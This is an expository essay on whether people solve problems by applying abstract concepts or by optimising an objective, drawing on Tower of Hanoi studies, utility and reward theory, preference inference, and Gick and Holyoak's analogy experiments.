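# Whether people solve problems by applying abstract concepts or by optimising an objective

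## The two accounts and where their predictions differ

Psychologists use the term "problem solving" for what people do when they have a goal and do not yet know how to reach it. Researchers have described it in two broad ways. On the concept account, people solve problems mainly by matching them to abstract concepts and instances they already know. Someone whose washing machine will not drain treats it as another blocked sink and looks for the clog. On the optimisation account, people solve problems mainly by looking for the option that scores best on an objective, which is any rule that ranks or scores outcomes. The same person lists the possible repairs, estimates each one's cost and chance of working, and picks the best.

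Few researchers hold either view in its pure form, but the one they emphasise affects what they conclude from people's choices. Economists and AI researchers often infer what people want by assuming that people pick the option that best meets their objective. If people chose in some other way, such as by applying an abstract concept, the inference can be wrong.

### One puzzle, solved twice

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs, A, B and C, and a set of discs stacked on peg A in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to peg C, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs there are 27 positions, since each disc can sit on any of the three pegs and the size rule fixes the order on each peg. The shortest solution takes seven moves.

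*Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) describes one method, means-ends analysis, as a loop. The solver looks for the biggest difference between the present state and the goal, then for a move that would remove it. If something blocks that move, clearing the block becomes a subgoal, and the loop starts again on the subgoal. In the Tower of Hanoi, the biggest difference is the largest disc that is out of place. The discs here are numbered 1, 2 and 3, from smallest to largest.

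1. Disc 3 has to get to C, but disc 2 is in the way. Disc 2 must go to B, because C has to stay free. Disc 1 is on top of disc 2, so disc 1 must go to C. Move disc 1 to C.
2. Nothing now blocks disc 2. Move it to B.
3. Disc 3 is clear, but disc 1 occupies C. Move disc 1 to B.
4. Move disc 3 to C, where it stays.
5. The largest disc out of place is now disc 2, underneath disc 1. Disc 1 has to leave without occupying C. Move disc 1 to A.
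6. Move disc 2 to C.
7. Move disc 1 to C.

Solvers do most of their thinking before the first move, when they have to hold three nested goals in mind. Anderson reports that the time people spend on a move in this puzzle correlates strongly with the number of subgoals they must set before making it.

Another solver might see the discs as a tower rather than separately, as the first solver did. The textbook chapter *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* gives a recipe in which the solver moves everything above the biggest disc onto the spare peg, moves the biggest disc, then moves the rest on top of it. Moving the smaller tower is the same problem with one disc fewer, so the same recipe applies, down to a single disc, which the solver moves directly. If T(n) is the number of moves for n discs, the recipe gives T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1. That makes three moves for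 two discs and seven for three, or 2ⁿ − 1 in general. Someone who has grasped the pattern knows, without trying it, that five discs take 31 moves.

For three discs, the two methods give the same seven moves in the same order, so an observer who saw only the moves could not tell which method the solver had used.

In 1979 Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon published a recording of a woman thinking aloud as she worked on the five-disc Tower of Hanoi for about 90 minutes. VanLehn (1989) reanalysed it line by line in *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies*. She solved the five-disc puzzle three times with the same sequence of optimal moves, and only what she said changed. In the middle of the session she set goals for single discs. On a three-disc version she used means-ends analysis, announcing that "3 will have to go to C first", which required moving disc 2 to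 B, which in turn required moving disc 1 to C. By the end she was talking about moving "the top two disks" as a unit. VanLehn suspects that she kept her subgoaling strategy but replaced the concept "disc" with "pyramid". At one point she seems to have worked through a single position in both vocabularies to compare them.

This evidence comes from one person, and interpreting her pauses and half-sentences involves some guesswork. But VanLehn's model accounted for about 96% of her moves and stated goals, by a measure he admits is ad hoc. If the model is roughly right, she was planning with subgoals and changing her concepts in the same hour and a half.

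### Origins of the optimisation account

The clearest statement of the optimisation account comes from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few consistency rules, then there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of o times u(o). The theorem describes only the pattern of preferences and does not explain how anyone arrives at a choice.

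Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, uses the same form. The best way of acting is the one with the highest expected total reward over time. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising such a total. In the Tower, if each move loses one point and the task ends at the goal, the best possible score is −7. Concepts also have a role in this account, but they serve the objective. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, treats abstraction (keeping the features that matter for a purpose and dropping the rest) as essential to any agent with limited data and computing power. One of his tests of a good abstraction is that an agent using it can still behave near-optimally.

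In psychology, the story starts with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s began writing computer programs meant to solve problems the way people do. An early one, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in symbolic logic. According to *Human Problem Solving*, their 1971 summary of the theory, finding those proofs by brute force would have meant examining so many possibilities that the number has hundreds or thousands of digits. The program typically looked at about 50 branches because it used heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps. Newell and Simon came to see this selectivity as central to human thinking too.

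Their general theory was that people search a problem space, which consists of the states a problem can be in, the moves between them, and the start and goal states. For the Tower, the space is the 27 positions and the legal moves that connect them. Solvers generate parts of this space by making or imagining moves, so they don't need to hold all of it in mind.

Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, applied means-ends analysis to any task for which someone supplied a table matching differences to moves. They thought people used the method in everyday life too. Anderson quotes their example of a parent taking a son to nursery school, who needs a car to cover the distance, a battery to start the car, a repair shop to supply the battery and a telephone to call the shop.

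*The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) gives two reasons why the program failed as a general theory of how people solve problems. First, people often solve problems in other ways. James Greeno found that on the Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle (get three of each across a river in a two-person boat, with the missionaries never outnumbered), people work in short runs of forward moves, without a stack of subgoals. Second, programmers had to write a new table for each type of task, and a person facing an unfamiliar problem has no obvious place to get one. Anderson still rated means-ends analysis the premier human method and thought it innate, while Ohlsson counts its descendant as one of several strategies people use.

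### Searching is not the same as optimising

Search can solve a problem without optimising anything. In Newell and Simon's account, the search is for a state that passes a test. The General Problem Solver stops when no differences remain between the current state and the goal, without checking whether a shorter route existed. Hélie and Pizlo make this distinction in *When is psychology research useful in artificial intelligence?*, where any path from start to goal is a solution, but only a path that minimises the objective is optimal. Simon also argued that people often "satisfice", meaning that they take the first option that meets a set standard.

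The Tower of Hanoi can be modified so that the two accounts predict different solutions. Suppose each direct move between A and C carries a penalty of 30 points and every other move a penalty of one. The usual seven-move solution still reaches the goal, which has not changed, but its penalty is now 94 points because three of its moves go directly from A to C. The lowest possible penalty is 26 points, for a 26-move solution that sends every disc through B each time. Someone minimising the penalty has a reason to switch to this longer solution, but someone who is only searching for the goal does not.

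Adding scores to a search does not settle the question either. *Models of Problem Solving* (Goldwater, 2010) describes a simple model of a beginner at the Tower, who lists the legal moves, rates each one on local information, takes the highest and repeats. The beginner is maximising something, but the rating is only a proxy for progress. Suppose the beginner rates a position by how many discs are on C. After the first two correct moves disc 1 is on C, and the third correct move takes it off again, so the rating falls. The only move that keeps the rating from falling is to undo the previous one. The beginner will therefore move disc 2 back and forth indefinitely, maximising the rating at every step. In Missionaries and Cannibals the natural score is the number of people on the far bank. Ohlsson points out that this score misleads in the same way at certain points, which is why clever people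 get stuck there.

Ohlsson also argues that no experiment is ever likely to refute heuristic search. Anyone who solves an unfamiliar problem must try things, judge the results and change course when those are poor, and these are the components of search. If he's right, showing that people search gives very little support to the optimisation account. It also doesn't explain how people come up with a problem space to search in the first place, as Newell and Simon acknowledged.

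### Origins of the concept account

The Gestalt psychologists had taken that starting point decades earlier. Their opponents, the behaviourists, held that animals and people act on learned associations and otherwise proceed by trial and error, like Edward Thorndike's cats escaping from puzzle boxes. Wolfgang Köhler and his colleagues noticed that animals and people sometimes solve a problem without any trial and error beforehand. They explained this as restructuring, in which the solver comes to see the parts of the situation in a different relation to each other. Ohlsson complains that they never explained how a bad structure turns into a better one.

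In an example from Hélie and Pizlo, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the problem is to find when they covered half of it. Many people try to write an equation for the growth from day one and get nowhere. If they start from the full lake and go back one day, they get the answer, day 59, without an equation. The effort here goes into finding the right description of the problem, which leaves hardly anything to search.

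Research on analogy developed this idea further. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, from 1983, treats an analogy as a match between the relations in two situations, whatever the objects in them look like. In The MIT Press Reader's interview *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, the psychologist Keith Holyoak illustrates this with a proverb about two dogs who fight over a bone while a third runs off with it. Two companies are in the same position if they fight for market share until debt weakens them both and they lose out to a rival. A person who notices the similarity can apply the proverb's warning to the companies. Douglas Hofstadter goes further and regards analogy as the core of all thought. In his view, even calling something a chair is an analogy with earlier chairs.

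François Chollet, an AI researcher, builds a definition of intelligence on the same ground. In *Deep Learning with Python* he proposes what he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis: experience looks endlessly varied but consists of a fairly small number of elements, recombined. Intelligence is then the ability to extract those elements as reusable abstractions and put them together on the fly to model a new situation. What counts for him is efficiency. A player who has to enumerate every possible chess move to find the best one is, by his standard, not very intelligent. (Efficiency is itself a quantity one can maximise, and Chollet recommends doing so, which means that an objective comes back in at the level of designing or judging a mind.)

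### What "optimises" and "concept" can mean

Both key words are slippery, and people on opposite sides of this argument often turn out to be using them differently.

Explicit optimisation means representing an objective, comparing candidate options against it and picking one that scores high. A computer does this when it lays out all 27 positions of the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, counts the moves in each route and picks the shortest.

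As-if optimisation is behaviour that matches the maximum of some objective, whatever process produced it. A mechanical rule for the three-disc Tower of Hanoi can produce such behaviour. On every odd move, the solver shifts the smallest disc one step round the cycle A, C, B, A. On every even move, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc alone. Anyone who follows this rule makes the seven optimal moves without scoring or comparing options, or knowing the goal.

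A less contrived case is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 10¹⁷ possible tours, far too many for anyone to compare in a minute. Yet Hélie and Pizlo report that people draw a tour very close to the shortest in about that time, and that the time they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of cities. Hélie and Pizlo favour the explanation that people group nearby cities into clusters, choose an order for the clusters and then solve each cluster separately. They describe this as a chain of small local optimisations on a simplified picture, so people may still be doing some explicit optimising. But people struggle to find good tours when the distances no longer behave like distances on a flat map, because their near-perfect performance depended on the clusters.

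Amortised optimisation means using a response learned from past optimisation instead of searching again. A typical case is someone who worked out the best route to the office years ago and now just drives it. Anderson reports that Newell had a similar view of practice, in which people learn which moves apply as they get to know a kind of problem, and stop searching among the alternatives.

"Concept" also has several meanings. It can mean a category, such as "blocked disc". It can mean a relational schema, which is defined by how its parts relate. For example, "clear the small things aside, move the big thing, put the small things back" applies to furniture as well as discs. Or it can mean a program, which is a procedure with slots to fill in. The recursive recipe for the Tower is a program because it works for any number of discs and any choice of pegs.

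A person can move from one of these towards another. On VanLehn's reading, the woman in the recording began with little more than an observation about two particular discs on particular pegs. She then developed it into a program one variable at a time, extending the rule first to other discs, then to other destinations, and then to other starting pegs, each time because the narrower version had failed in a new position.

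### What a mind computes and how it does so

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated the question of what a system computes, and why, from that of what steps it uses. In the Tower, a perfect player computes the next move on the shortest path from each of the 26 positions other than the goal. The player could do this by searching the problem space, keeping a stack of subgoals, or looking up the move in a memorised table with 26 entries.

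Many disputes between the two accounts mix up what people compute with how they compute it. The claim that people choose the best move is about what they compute, and the claim that they recognise a pattern is about how, so both can be true of the same person making the same move. As-if optimisation is a claim about what people compute, so evidence for it does not count against the concept account, which is mostly about process. The real rival to the concept account is explicit optimisation. Resource-rational models, which work out the best use of limited time, memory and computation, make claims about both what people compute and how, so they need particular care.

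Simon and Newell argued that predicting that a rabbit will come out of the hat does not explain the trick, and that a program that reaches the right answers explains human thinking only if it reaches them the way people do. They added that the better adapted a system is to its task, the more its behaviour reflects the task and the less it reveals about the system. The system's limits show when the task strains them. An experiment in which everyone does well is therefore close to useless for deciding between the two accounts. The informative experiments change something and test where people's performance gets worse.

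### Rival predictions

The table lists the predictions of each account, in its pure form, for when an experimenter does this. No single row is decisive, because each account can explain a result that seems to count against it. Optimisers still have to build a problem space from the words on the page, so rewording a problem could mislead them too. A person relying on amortised responses will keep old habits after the goal changes, much as someone attached to a familiar concept would. A strong case would need results from several rows that favour the same account.

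| What to look at | Concept account | Optimisation account |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new problems | Good when the solver notices shared relations, even across very different subjects; poor when the likeness goes unnoticed | Depends on the size of the new problem space and how well the solver can score options in it |
| Rewording the same problem | Large effect, because different words call up different concepts | Little effect while the states, moves and objective stay the same |
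| Errors | Solvers apply a concept that fits badly, and repeat the same mistake | Solvers cut the search short; errors rise with its depth and fall when mistakes cost more |
| What solvers remember | Relations and roles, with the surface details fading | Which states and moves scored well |
| Changing the goal or the costs | Solvers keep to the old pattern until another concept fits better | Solvers recalculate, and switch once a different option scores best |

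## What formal arguments can settle

Suppose a beginner at the Tower of Hanoi moves disc 2 back and forth indefinitely. This play is optimal under a scoring rule that gives one point for every move this beginner makes and deducts one for any other move, even though the beginner looks like a poor optimiser.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a general way to construct a reward that a person's behaviour maximises. Let π(s) be the action the person takes in situation s. The reward for taking action a in situation s is +1 if a = π(s) and −1 otherwise. Anyone who follows π earns the maximum reward at every step, so π is optimal. If the person's actions also depend on the past, s can include the past.

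Any fixed behaviour maximises some utility function, so "people maximise something" is true of everybody and predicts nothing. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* made this point prominent in a debate about whether advanced AI will pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* disputes his conclusion but illustrates his premise with a creature that only twitches, which maximises expected utility if given a suitable utility function.

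### Limits on the objective

The claim can rule out some behaviour once we restrict what the objective can reward. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces the problem to utility functions defined over whole histories of actions, which can trivially describe any behaviour. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a narrower kind, which gives value only to the state of the world at a final time. If a Tower solver cares only about where the discs are after seven moves, and ranks the finished tower highest, the beginner is making a mistake. Even under this restriction, a solver who values all final positions equally can do anything and still be optimal.

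*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures goal-directedness by restricting which utility functions are considered. The analyst picks a variable, such as whether a mouse gets some cheese, and considers every utility function defined on it. The mouse is goal-directed towards the cheese to the extent that its moves match what we would predict if it were optimising one of those functions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the result depends heavily on the analyst's choices. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes. Every move is then optimal, and whether the mouse counts as seeking the hole depends on how the analyst sets up the model. They conclude that such measures show how well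 a model fits and cannot be objective. That seems right, but the objection is less damaging than it sounds, because an analyst who states the model in advance can still find that it fits badly.

An optimisation model's good fit to behaviour is also weak evidence that people optimise. In most texts a few words are very common and the rest are rare, in a regular pattern called Zipf's law. *The eureka fallacy of optimization* recounts how Benoit Mandelbrot derived this pattern by assuming that people optimise the efficiency of their language. Herbert Simon got similar distributions from a random growth process with no purpose.

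The same essay shows how a theorist can change where the optimising happens when someone questions the objective. A researcher agrees to mentor a young academic at another university and denies doing it for favours, a better CV or reputation. A determined theorist replies that the researcher is following a norm, which evolved because it keeps people's commitments in balance. The theorist can still use the word "optimising", but it now describes a cultural process that took years rather than a decision that took seconds.

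### What the utility theorem and the reward hypothesis claim

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is more demanding, because it rests on four axioms that a person can fail to meet. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view at all breaks the axiom.
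- Transitivity: someone who likes the apple at least as much as the banana, and the banana at least as much as the chocolate, likes the apple at least as much as the chocolate.
- Independence: someone who prefers the apple to the banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads.
- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the other two, there is some probability p at which a gamble on the apple, with chocolate as the losing prize, is exactly as good as the banana.

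The proof builds the utility function from the person's own answers. It assigns the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. The person then states the probability p of getting the apple that would make a gamble between apple and chocolate as good as the banana. If the answer is 0.7, the banana's utility is 0.7, and the person should prefer a banana to a fifty-fifty gamble, which has a utility of 0.5. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

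The 0.7 only summarises the person's preferences. The theorem does not settle whether real people satisfy the axioms or what counts as an outcome. Someone who would pay to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana and an apple for a cherry has circular preferences, which violate transitivity. But if "an apple got in exchange for a banana" is a different outcome from "an apple given up for a cherry", the preferences are no longer circular. The theorem also does not show that violating the axioms is a mistake. People often add that anyone who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility risks following a plan that is worse than another available one. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes this added claim, which is not part of the theorem.

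Sutton's reward hypothesis needs more than the four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that under those four, the change in utility each time the history grows by one step is always a suitable reward. But this reward can depend on the entire history, which a limited agent may be unable to store. They prove that a suitable reward can depend only on the latest experience if and only if one further axiom also holds. Under this axiom, putting an experience t before two possible futures scales the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. The utility of t followed by a history h is then r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for t.

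Ordinary goals can break this axiom. Suppose a commuter can take a coast road or a hill road, and wants to go home by whichever one she didn't take that morning. Suppose also that the reward for each journey doesn't depend on the other journey. For "coast, then hill" to beat "coast, then coast", the hill road must earn more in the evening. But for "hill, then coast" to beat "hill, then hill", the coast road must earn more, so no reward of this kind can express her goal. One can if the description of the evening includes which road she took in the morning. Whether a reward can express her goal therefore depends on what the analyst includes in the description.

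*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the reward hypothesis rules out goals that a person cannot compare or measure on one scale. If someone cannot rank justice against mercy and isn't indifferent between them, no single reward expresses their purpose.

None of this concerns how people think. One objection is that experiments have shown people violating the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. This reply defends the hypothesis but makes it useless as evidence that people solve problems by optimising.

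### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why an observer needs assumptions beyond a person's behaviour to infer what that person wants. They represent a person as a reward function R, which scores actions in situations, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Behaviour is then π = p(R), and the observer sees only π.

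"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Take a woman who always chooses tea when a canteen offers her tea or coffee. At least three splits fit her perfectly.

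| Split | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What to bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Tea |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Either |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Coffee |

Watching her for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and the three splits still predict the same behaviour in all of them. They differ only in what they imply would be good for her.

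A preference for simple explanations favours the three empty splits in the table, including the absurd-looking anti-rational one, over a sensible account of a real person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any split that fits the behaviour π can be used to compute it, so the split's program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each split in the table needs only that program and a few extra lines, so all three are close to the minimum length. A sensible account needs much more, because it has to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what a person will pay for things, and why the shift seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

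Even if the observer found the sensible split between planner and reward, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back would give the same behaviour from a program of almost the same length. The observer therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible split is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, but nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. Second, they give only qualitative reasons for thinking that the sensible split is long, and they label the claim a conjecture. The sign reversal doesn't depend on that conjecture, so it is the more secure half of the result.

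Adding assumptions about rationality helps, but choices can still have more than one explanation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents who plan ahead for a reward, and shows that their choices do not determine the reward, their beliefs and how heavily they discount the future all at once. Beliefs are easier to recover if the analyst can take the reward as known, as with a server who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a similar problem in noisy choices between pairs of options. Suppose the woman takes tea 88% of the time, which is about 2 on the log-odds scale. In this model, the 2 is her default pull towards tea plus the difference in reward multiplied by how much attention she pays to that difference. If she pays full attention, she may value tea 2 units more and have no default,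 or value coffee 1 unit more and have a default pull of 3 towards tea. More data of the same kind cannot show which is true.

Yet people judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these do not come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions. (What to assume when inferring human values in practice is a separate problem.)

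Both accounts of problem solving can fit the same behaviour. Someone who classes the moment as "tea break" and takes tea, without consulting any ranking, behaves exactly like someone who compares the drinks and prefers tea. Telling them apart requires evidence about the steps between the situation and the choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show how knowing a person's algorithm could reveal what they want. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls, and her algorithm could be either of two. In the first, she wants to win, so she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she loves Bob and wants him to win, so she estimates her chance from his confident manner and calls if it is *below* one half. Anyone who could read the algorithm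 would know which Alice was playing, but they would have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and human brains don't have such labels.

### Similarity has the same problem

The concept account has a problem similar to that of the empty objective. Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, pointed out that any two things are alike in countless respects. A blocked sink and the moon, for example, are both heavier than a teaspoon and older than this morning.

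A blocked sink, a blocked washing machine, a teapot and the moon can form 16 sets, including the empty set. Any two of these things appear together in exactly four of the sets. If every set counts as a shared property, the sink is as similar to the moon as it is to the washing machine. Similarity only becomes informative once someone decides which properties matter.

The explanation "she solved it by recognising a familiar concept" can therefore fit any behaviour, because the concept can be defined as "situations in which she does what she just did". This explains as little as saying that she maximised a reward given only for the observed behaviour.

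Gentner's structure-mapping theory narrows what counts as an analogy by counting matching relations and ignoring most other resemblances. But someone still has to write down the relations in each situation before matching them. If a theorist describes both the washing machine and the sink as "liquid held back by an obstruction in a pipe", the match is guaranteed. Experimenters studying analogy therefore need some reason, independent of the solution, to think that the solver described the situations that way.

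### Counting the cost of thinking

So far, the optimiser has had unlimited time to think. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that a chess program can be guaranteed to choose the right move and take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do it. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility while taking the costs of deliberation into account. Resource-rational analysis develops the idea into a general formula. Among the methods m that a person could use, the best is the one that maximises

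E[U(m)] − C(m) − K(m)

where E[U(m)] is the expected utility of the results, C(m) is the cost of the computation and K(m) is the cost of holding the representation the method needs.

With five discs, the Tower of Hanoi has 243 positions. A solver could memorise the best move for each of the 242 that are not the goal, which makes C almost zero and K large. The recursive recipe takes only a few lines to store, so K is small, but the solver has to keep track of subgoals while using it, which raises C. Both methods finish in 31 moves, so they have equal utility and the choice between them depends on C and K. The recipe is better for someone who will meet the puzzle once, but the table might be better for a machine with ample memory that will meet it a million times.

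If the solver in Good's proposal has to work out the best method before each decision, doing so also takes time and may be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well in its environment as any program that its hardware could run. A designer, evolution or years of practice may have found the program, and the agent need not compare anything while running it. A person who solves problems entirely by applying familiar concepts could therefore be bounded-optimal.

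This makes resource-rational analysis more compatible with the concept account than its vocabulary suggests. It also allows empty explanations again, because a theorist can make whatever method a person used look rational by assuming that it took little effort and that every alternative would have taken a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related move, in which a theorist reclassifies biases as the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment. They think this is extremely difficult to do in practice and relies on the plainly false assumption that human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

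### Is choosing a concept a form of optimisation?

A defender of the optimisation account can now go on the attack. Every abstraction discards something, and some choices of what to discard are better than others. Abel requires a good abstraction to be cheap to learn and to cut the time spent on planning or learning, as well as to preserve near-optimal behaviour. One part of his thesis treats the choice as a trade between compression and value. In outline, the best abstraction minimises

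(size of the abstract description) + β × (value lost by acting on it)

where β sets how much performance matters. At β = 0 lost value doesn't count, so the cheapest description lumps every situation together. As β rises, it pays to keep more distinctions. On this view, "blocked pipe" is a good concept because it drops the colour of the washing machine and keeps what affects the repair. Value-guided construal, a recent model of human planning, applies similar reasoning to how people simplify a task.

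If that is right, the concept account looks like a special case of the optimisation account. A defender of the concept account can reply that the formula describes which concept would be best, but not how anyone acquired it. A child may have learned "blocked pipe" from a parent without comparing it with any alternative.

*Cognitive and Computational Complexity* (Pantsar, 2019) gives an example in which John and Mary both see a red sky at sunrise and decide not to go sailing. John remembers the saying about red skies and sailors, while Mary works out from the light and the usual wind that bad weather is coming. Both may well have made the best decision.

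Some theorists argue that if evolution optimised human thinking for its tasks, knowing the optimal solution to a problem should also reveal a good deal about the process people use to solve it. Pantsar objects that people often use methods with more steps than necessary, such as drawing a diagram for a problem they could solve without one. The diagram is computationally inefficient but makes the problem easier for a person. Regina Fabry and Pantsar argue in *A fresh look at research strategies in computational cognitive science* (2019) that what is optimal for a person depends on the symbols and practices that person has learned. To predict the method, one would therefore already need to know a lot about the process.

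The defender of concepts can reply that an objective ranks outcomes, and someone has to divide the world into outcomes before ranking them. The commuter's goal became a reward only after "evening" was split into "evening after the coast road" and "evening after the hill road". So optimisation presupposes concepts about as much as good concepts presuppose an objective, and neither argument shows whether a solver applies concepts or optimises first, or whether a solver does either.

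### Commitments that make the accounts testable

Deciding between the accounts requires claims about process that could turn out false. Someone who says that people optimise should name the objective before seeing the behaviour, limit it to outcomes that can be described without mentioning that behaviour, and say which options people compare. If they include the time or effort of thinking, they should measure it independently. Someone who says that people apply concepts should specify the concept's content in advance, say what in the situation triggers it, and find evidence of it outside the solution it is supposed to explain.

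Suppose an experimenter charges people a cent a point in the Tower with a 30-point penalty on direct moves between A and C, and they keep paying 94 cents for the seven-move solution when the 26-move detour costs 26 cents. A defender of optimisation can say that the 19 extra moves are tiresome, but then avoiding them must be worth at least 68 cents to these people, or about 3.6 cents a move. The experimenter can test this by asking the same people what they would charge to make 19 pointless moves. If they would do it for ten cents, effort does not explain their choice.

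A defender of concepts might say that these people think of the task as moving a tower, and that their usual way of moving it doesn't include the detour. That explanation also needs a separate check. People who think in towers should talk about "the top two disks" as a unit, as VanLehn's solver did by the end of her session, and people who still think in single discs should be less attached to the old solution. If both groups respond to the penalty in the same way, the tower concept doesn't explain why people keep the old solution.

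## Experiments on solving a problem by analogy

To test whether people solve problems by applying a concept, psychologists teach some people how to solve one problem, give them another about a different subject, and check whether the lesson changes their answers. Because the experimenters choose the lesson, they know the concept in advance and don't have to infer it from the solutions it is meant to explain.

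### The tumour and the fortress

Much of this research uses a problem from the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a patient's stomach tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it, and surgery is impossible. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. A good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour and add up to a strong dose there. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, and he had to prompt both of them.

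In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a story to read first. A general wants to capture a fortress. Roads radiate from it, and the dictator inside has mined them all. Small groups can cross the mines safely, but a large force would set them off, and the dictator would then destroy many villages in retaliation. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress, so he splits it into small groups that take different roads and arrive together.

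In the first experiment, 40 students worked on the radiation problem in four groups of ten. Three groups read the story, each with a different ending, and the experimenter told them to try using it as a hint. The table gives the percentage of each group that proposed each solution.

| Ending of the story | Converging weak rays | Strong rays down an open passage, such as the gullet | Operating to reach the tumour |
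|---|---|---|---|
| The army splits up | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| The army finds a road without mines | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| The army digs a tunnel | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| No story | 0% | 20% | 50% |

Each solution was most common in the group whose story ended in the matching way. If the stories had merely put people in an inventive mood, the three groups would have given similar answers. But ten people is a small group, and three of those who read about the divided army found the solution only after the experimenter prompted them to go back to the story. The second experiment used printed booklets, so nobody could prompt the students. Of the 47 who read about the divided army, 76% proposed converging rays, compared with 8% of the 50 who read no story. The groups differed only in what they had read, so this is good evidence that a concept can cause a solution.

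The stories also led people to poor solutions, an error that the concept account predicts. In a third experiment, 45 students first thought up their own ways of taking the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down a single road in turn, ten then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. This doesn't work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue alike. But Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including ones people later rejected, so some of these students may not have thought their suggestion would work.

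All of this is compatible with the optimisation account. In the first experiment, people rated the converging rays far more practical than their other ideas (1.4 against 4.6, on a scale where 1 was best). Perhaps the story gave them another option, and they preferred it because it scored well. One student's recording partly fits this reading. The student considered repeated weak doses, then checked them against the goal and doubted them because weak rays don't affect the tumour. The student then went back to the story, and the analogy supplied the idea of converging rays.

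Yet the story also seems to have kept people from thinking of some other solutions. In the booklet experiment, people who read the divided-army story offered an average of 1.2 other ideas, compared with 2.1 ideas among people with no story. Only 2% of the story's readers thought of protecting the tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of people with no story. A thorough optimiser would have kept looking, although someone satisficing would have had a reason to stop.

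### How a mapping produces a solution

Gentner's structure-mapping theory explains how a person could use the army story to solve the ray problem. In the 1980s she, Brian Falkenhainer and Kenneth Forbus turned it into a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine. The program works on descriptions made of objects, relations between objects, and higher-order relations, which connect one relation to another. The table gives simplified descriptions of the story and the problem. "One-route" means attacking at full strength along one path, and "destroy(army, villages)" leaves out the mines and the dictator's revenge.

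| | Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | army, fortress, villages | rays, tumour, tissue |
| Relations | surround(villages, fortress) | surround(tissue, tumour) |
| | destroy(army, villages) | destroy(rays, tissue) |
| | capture(army, fortress) | destroy(rays, tumour) |
| | one-route(army, fortress) | one-route(rays, tumour) |
| Higher-order relation | prevent(destroy(army, villages), one-route(army, fortress)) | prevent(destroy(rays, tissue), one-route(rays, tumour)) |

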